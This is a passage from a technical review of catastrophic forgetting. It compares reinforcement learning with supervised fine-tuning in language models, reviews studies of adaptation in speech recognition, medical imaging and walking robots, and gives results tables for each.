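Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.3. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, so their probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14. If every solution in the supervised data uses B, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards always answering B. Both models would then be right every time, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is 0.36 for the reinforcement learning model and 2.30 for the supervised one.

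A curve fitted to this kind of divergence, measured in the opposite direction and only on the new task, explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small network that classified digits as odd or even and was then tested on pictures of clothing, such a curve explained 96 per cent, while the distance the weights had moved, with each weight scaled by its Fisher importance, explained 58 per cent. The Fisher regulariser may therefore be penalising the wrong quantity, although this comparison comes from a network with only three layers.

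Two further experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm. In the digit network, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's original answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A supervised model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model showed the same trade-off as that model. In *RL's Razor*, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well, which rules out learning what not to say as the source of the benefit.

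Several later papers support parts of this account.

- *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction following in models that had gone through further reinforcement learning.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the task more slowly, and the divergence in outputs did not fully predict forgetting.
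- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found limits to the advantage in a simplified model built from bell curves. Supervised training could forget less when the original answers formed a single cluster, and reinforcement learning was more robust when they formed several.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used tasks that were too similar, or datasets old enough that the model could have seen them in pre-training. Their own sequence has five recent tasks that combine pictures and text: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The model sees each task once and keeps no old data. They then test it on all five tasks and on outside benchmarks that give eleven scores. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B with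 two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, and the paper's own method, CPO.

| Average accuracy (%) | Each task, just after training on it | Same tasks, after all five | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

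Standard reinforcement learning lost 11 to 14 points on the five tasks and 6 to 9 on the outside benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lost 22 and 15, respectively. Both sides therefore agree that supervised fine-tuning forgets more, but they disagree about whether reinforcement learning's loss is small enough to ignore. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time, so a long sequence of unfamiliar tasks is a harder test than theirs.

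The two teams also disagree about where to measure the change in the model's answers. Luo and colleagues prove that the average score on an old task falls by at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer and D is the average divergence per token (a word or piece of a word), measured on prompts from the old task. The bound is very loose. For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of only 0.0002 allows a fall of 0.1. It mainly shows that the divergence should be measured on the old prompts, and that new prompts can replace them only if the tasks are similar. The same limit applies to a teacher's answers on the road camera's winter pictures. Adding a penalty measured on the new task to GRPO raised the 4B model's final accuracy from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across the three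 model sizes they tested.

CPO uses no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them, on the theory that these weights tend to have high Fisher importance. Protecting a random set of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.2 per cent, close to GSPO's. CPO protects no weights during the first task, so it does not directly protect what the model learned in pre-training. Its average on the outside benchmarks rose above the original model's, but accuracy on one of them, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent.

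Smaller updates could also make reinforcement learning look better at preventing forgetting than it is. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on a second stream, which covered simulated household tasks, shopping and search. Its GSM8K score stayed at 63.0 per cent, but they used a tenth of the mathematics stream's learning rate and made one pass through the data instead of five. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because they compared models with similar accuracy on the new task.

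### The order of a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the set of training questions never changes, because the model's answers change as it learns. Shen, Milani and colleagues isolated this effect in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026). They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained the original model on them with supervised learning, once in the order the answers had appeared and once shuffled. Both supervised runs used the same starting weights, data and number of updates, so this is a cleaner test of order than the permutations of image domains.

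They measured forgetting as "unrecovered loss", which is the best accuracy the model had reached on each test question, including before training, minus its final accuracy on that question. They also estimated how often the model would solve a question at least once in 64 attempts.

| | Unrecovered loss, original order | Unrecovered loss, shuffled | Solved in 64 attempts (%), original order | Solved in 64 attempts (%), shuffled |
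|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 46.8 | 52.1 |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 71.2 | 77.6 |

Shuffling also reduced unrecovered loss in the other two programming runs. With the original order, the model reached higher peaks in all six settings but ended with lower single-attempt accuracy in four. Shuffling is impossible during live training because it needs answers the model has not yet written. Replaying earlier successes is possible, and it reduced unrecovered loss in every setting, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. Unrecovered loss does not distinguish between skills learned in pre-training and skills gained during the run.

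### Speech recognition

In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) tested a recogniser that passes the output of a speech encoder through a small connecting layer to a language model, which writes the transcript. The source domain was 38 hours of recordings about banking, insurance and healthcare. During adaptation they froze the encoder and the connecting layer and trained only LoRA matrices in the language model.

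Before adaptation, the recogniser got 12.8 per cent of words wrong on the source test and 8.0 per cent on the target, a separate set of banking recordings. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the target recordings, paired with correct transcripts. This lowered target error but raised source error, even though banking was one of the three source subjects. Adapting on target transcripts without audio, or on a mixture of transcripts and some audio, also improved target accuracy and limited the damage to source accuracy.

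In the text-only and mixed runs, half of every training batch came from the source domain, so the model kept training on old material. The paired-audio run had no such rehearsal, so these results do not show that text is safer than audio. A fair comparison would need a text-only run without source data. A company without that data could not copy the successful versions.

The model also learned less from text-only adaptation. With the full banking set, its error was 6.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 for paired audio and 4.2 for the mixture. In text-only adaptation, the language model was trained on clean or artificially misspelled text, which differs from what the connecting layer produces from real speech.

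### Medical images

Medical imaging tests are closer to the camera's situation because the models adapt without labels or source data. As described earlier, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* attributes collapse to a lopsided mix of predictions that exists before adaptation and gets worse under entropy minimisation. The paper tests this on four medical datasets, training models on images from some hospitals, organs or collections and adapting them to images from others. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on a fifth of the target images, which were held out from adaptation.

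| Balanced accuracy (%), ResNet | Unadapted | Tent | DeYO | Reweighted by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 96.5 |
| Tumour tissue, four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| Mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Brain scans | 42.9 | 44.3 | – | 44.0 |

Tent averaged 87.9 per cent accuracy on breast tissue, but on many pairs of hospitals it fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance for two classes. Tent improved accuracy on other pairs, which raised the average. If those pairs had reached 96.5 per cent, about four failures among the twenty pairs would be enough to produce Tent's average. The average is therefore a poor guide for a single hospital, which adapts the model to its own slides and could get either result.

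The unadapted model's bias fits these failures better than the number of classes, which does not explain them. Of the two hospitals described earlier, Tent collapsed at the one where the unadapted model's predictions were more lopsided. It collapsed there with two classes but stayed stable on the ten-class CIFAR-10-C in the long-stream tests. Adapting only on selected images does not guarantee better accuracy. DeYO, which does this, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it by ten points on tumour tissue.

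These tests, like those of the medical curriculum described earlier, measure accuracy only on the target data. A model that labels every slide from a new hospital as normal has probably also lost accuracy on slides from its original hospital, but the results do not show how much.

### Walking robots

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, found no measurable forgetting when they adapted a walking policy, a network that turns 49 sensor readings into joint movements for a simulated four-legged robot. The policy had learned to walk on flat ground by reinforcement learning, alongside a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will bring. After deployment, the robot receives no rewards or labels and keeps no data from its original training. The method freezes the critic and adjusts the policy to raise the critic's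 estimates for the policy's actions.

The full method, TEMPO, adds two safeguards. It favours actions for which the critic's estimate is less certain, which counters overconfidence, whereas Tent does the reverse. It also stores recent observations, prioritising those where the critic expects the least reward. On flat ground, the original policy earned a reward of 25.6. On very rocky ground with five kilograms on the robot's body, it earned 7.8, and TEMPO raised this to 14.6.

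To test for forgetting, Alfarra and colleagues increased the load step by step while the policy adapted, then removed it and returned the robot to flat ground. They then stopped all updates, which makes this the strictest of the three protocols described at the beginning. The adapted policy matched the original immediately, with or without TEMPO's safeguards. Adapting on flat ground did no harm either.

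Three differences from image classifiers could explain this.

- **The learning signal.** The critic learned from real rewards and stays frozen, so the policy's mistakes cannot corrupt it. An image model that trains on its own predictions has no such fixed reference. The critic can still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but its errors do not grow with each update.
- **The size of the update.** The method takes one step for every 128 control steps, with a learning rate of 0.000005. The optimiser it uses, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a thousand updates would change a weight by at most about 0.005.
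- **The kind of shift.** A heavier load or a slippery floor changes how the robot's body responds, but the task is still to walk at a given speed. A stronger push that helps with a load may work just as well without one. In an image classifier, moving a boundary to recognise snowy signs can directly change the answer for clear ones.

Alfarra and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. They also tested a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original, but it only reduced performance. With four kilograms on one leg, the reward fell from 16.8 without the penalty to 15.6 with the strongest version. There was little forgetting to prevent, as in the REALM experiment on noisy images.

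Shenfeld and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm, fine-tuned it to pick up a can, and then tested it on opening and closing drawers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its skill with drawers as it learned the new task, while reinforcement learning largely preserved that skill.

Alfarra and colleagues also ran TEMPO on a physical robot with weights on two of its legs. After four minutes of adaptation, the robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Four minutes is about 12,000 control steps, enough for fewer than a hundred updates. They don't report testing the robot after removing the weights, so the evidence that TEMPO avoids forgetting comes only from simulation.

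### What laboratory streams leave out

Of these studies, that four-minute trial comes closest to a deployed system. The others use recorded data or simulation, where the researchers choose when conditions change and when old ones return. In real use, the changes can be irregular, and a road camera might get only three clear pictures in a week of snow.

Recorded streams also stay the same whatever the model does. People may speak more slowly to a recogniser that has just misheard them, and a robot that slips ends up in positions it would not otherwise have reached. Both effects change the data for the next update. The robot simulations include this feedback, but the image, speech and medical streams do not.

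The source model may also change. Hou and colleagues describe language models that go through several rounds of training before release and further revisions afterwards, each of which can make the model forget some of what it learned earlier. If the camera's supplier sends an improved summer model in March, the owner must choose between discarding the winter's adaptation and keeping a model built on the old version. The studies above hold the source model constant, so they do not test that choice.
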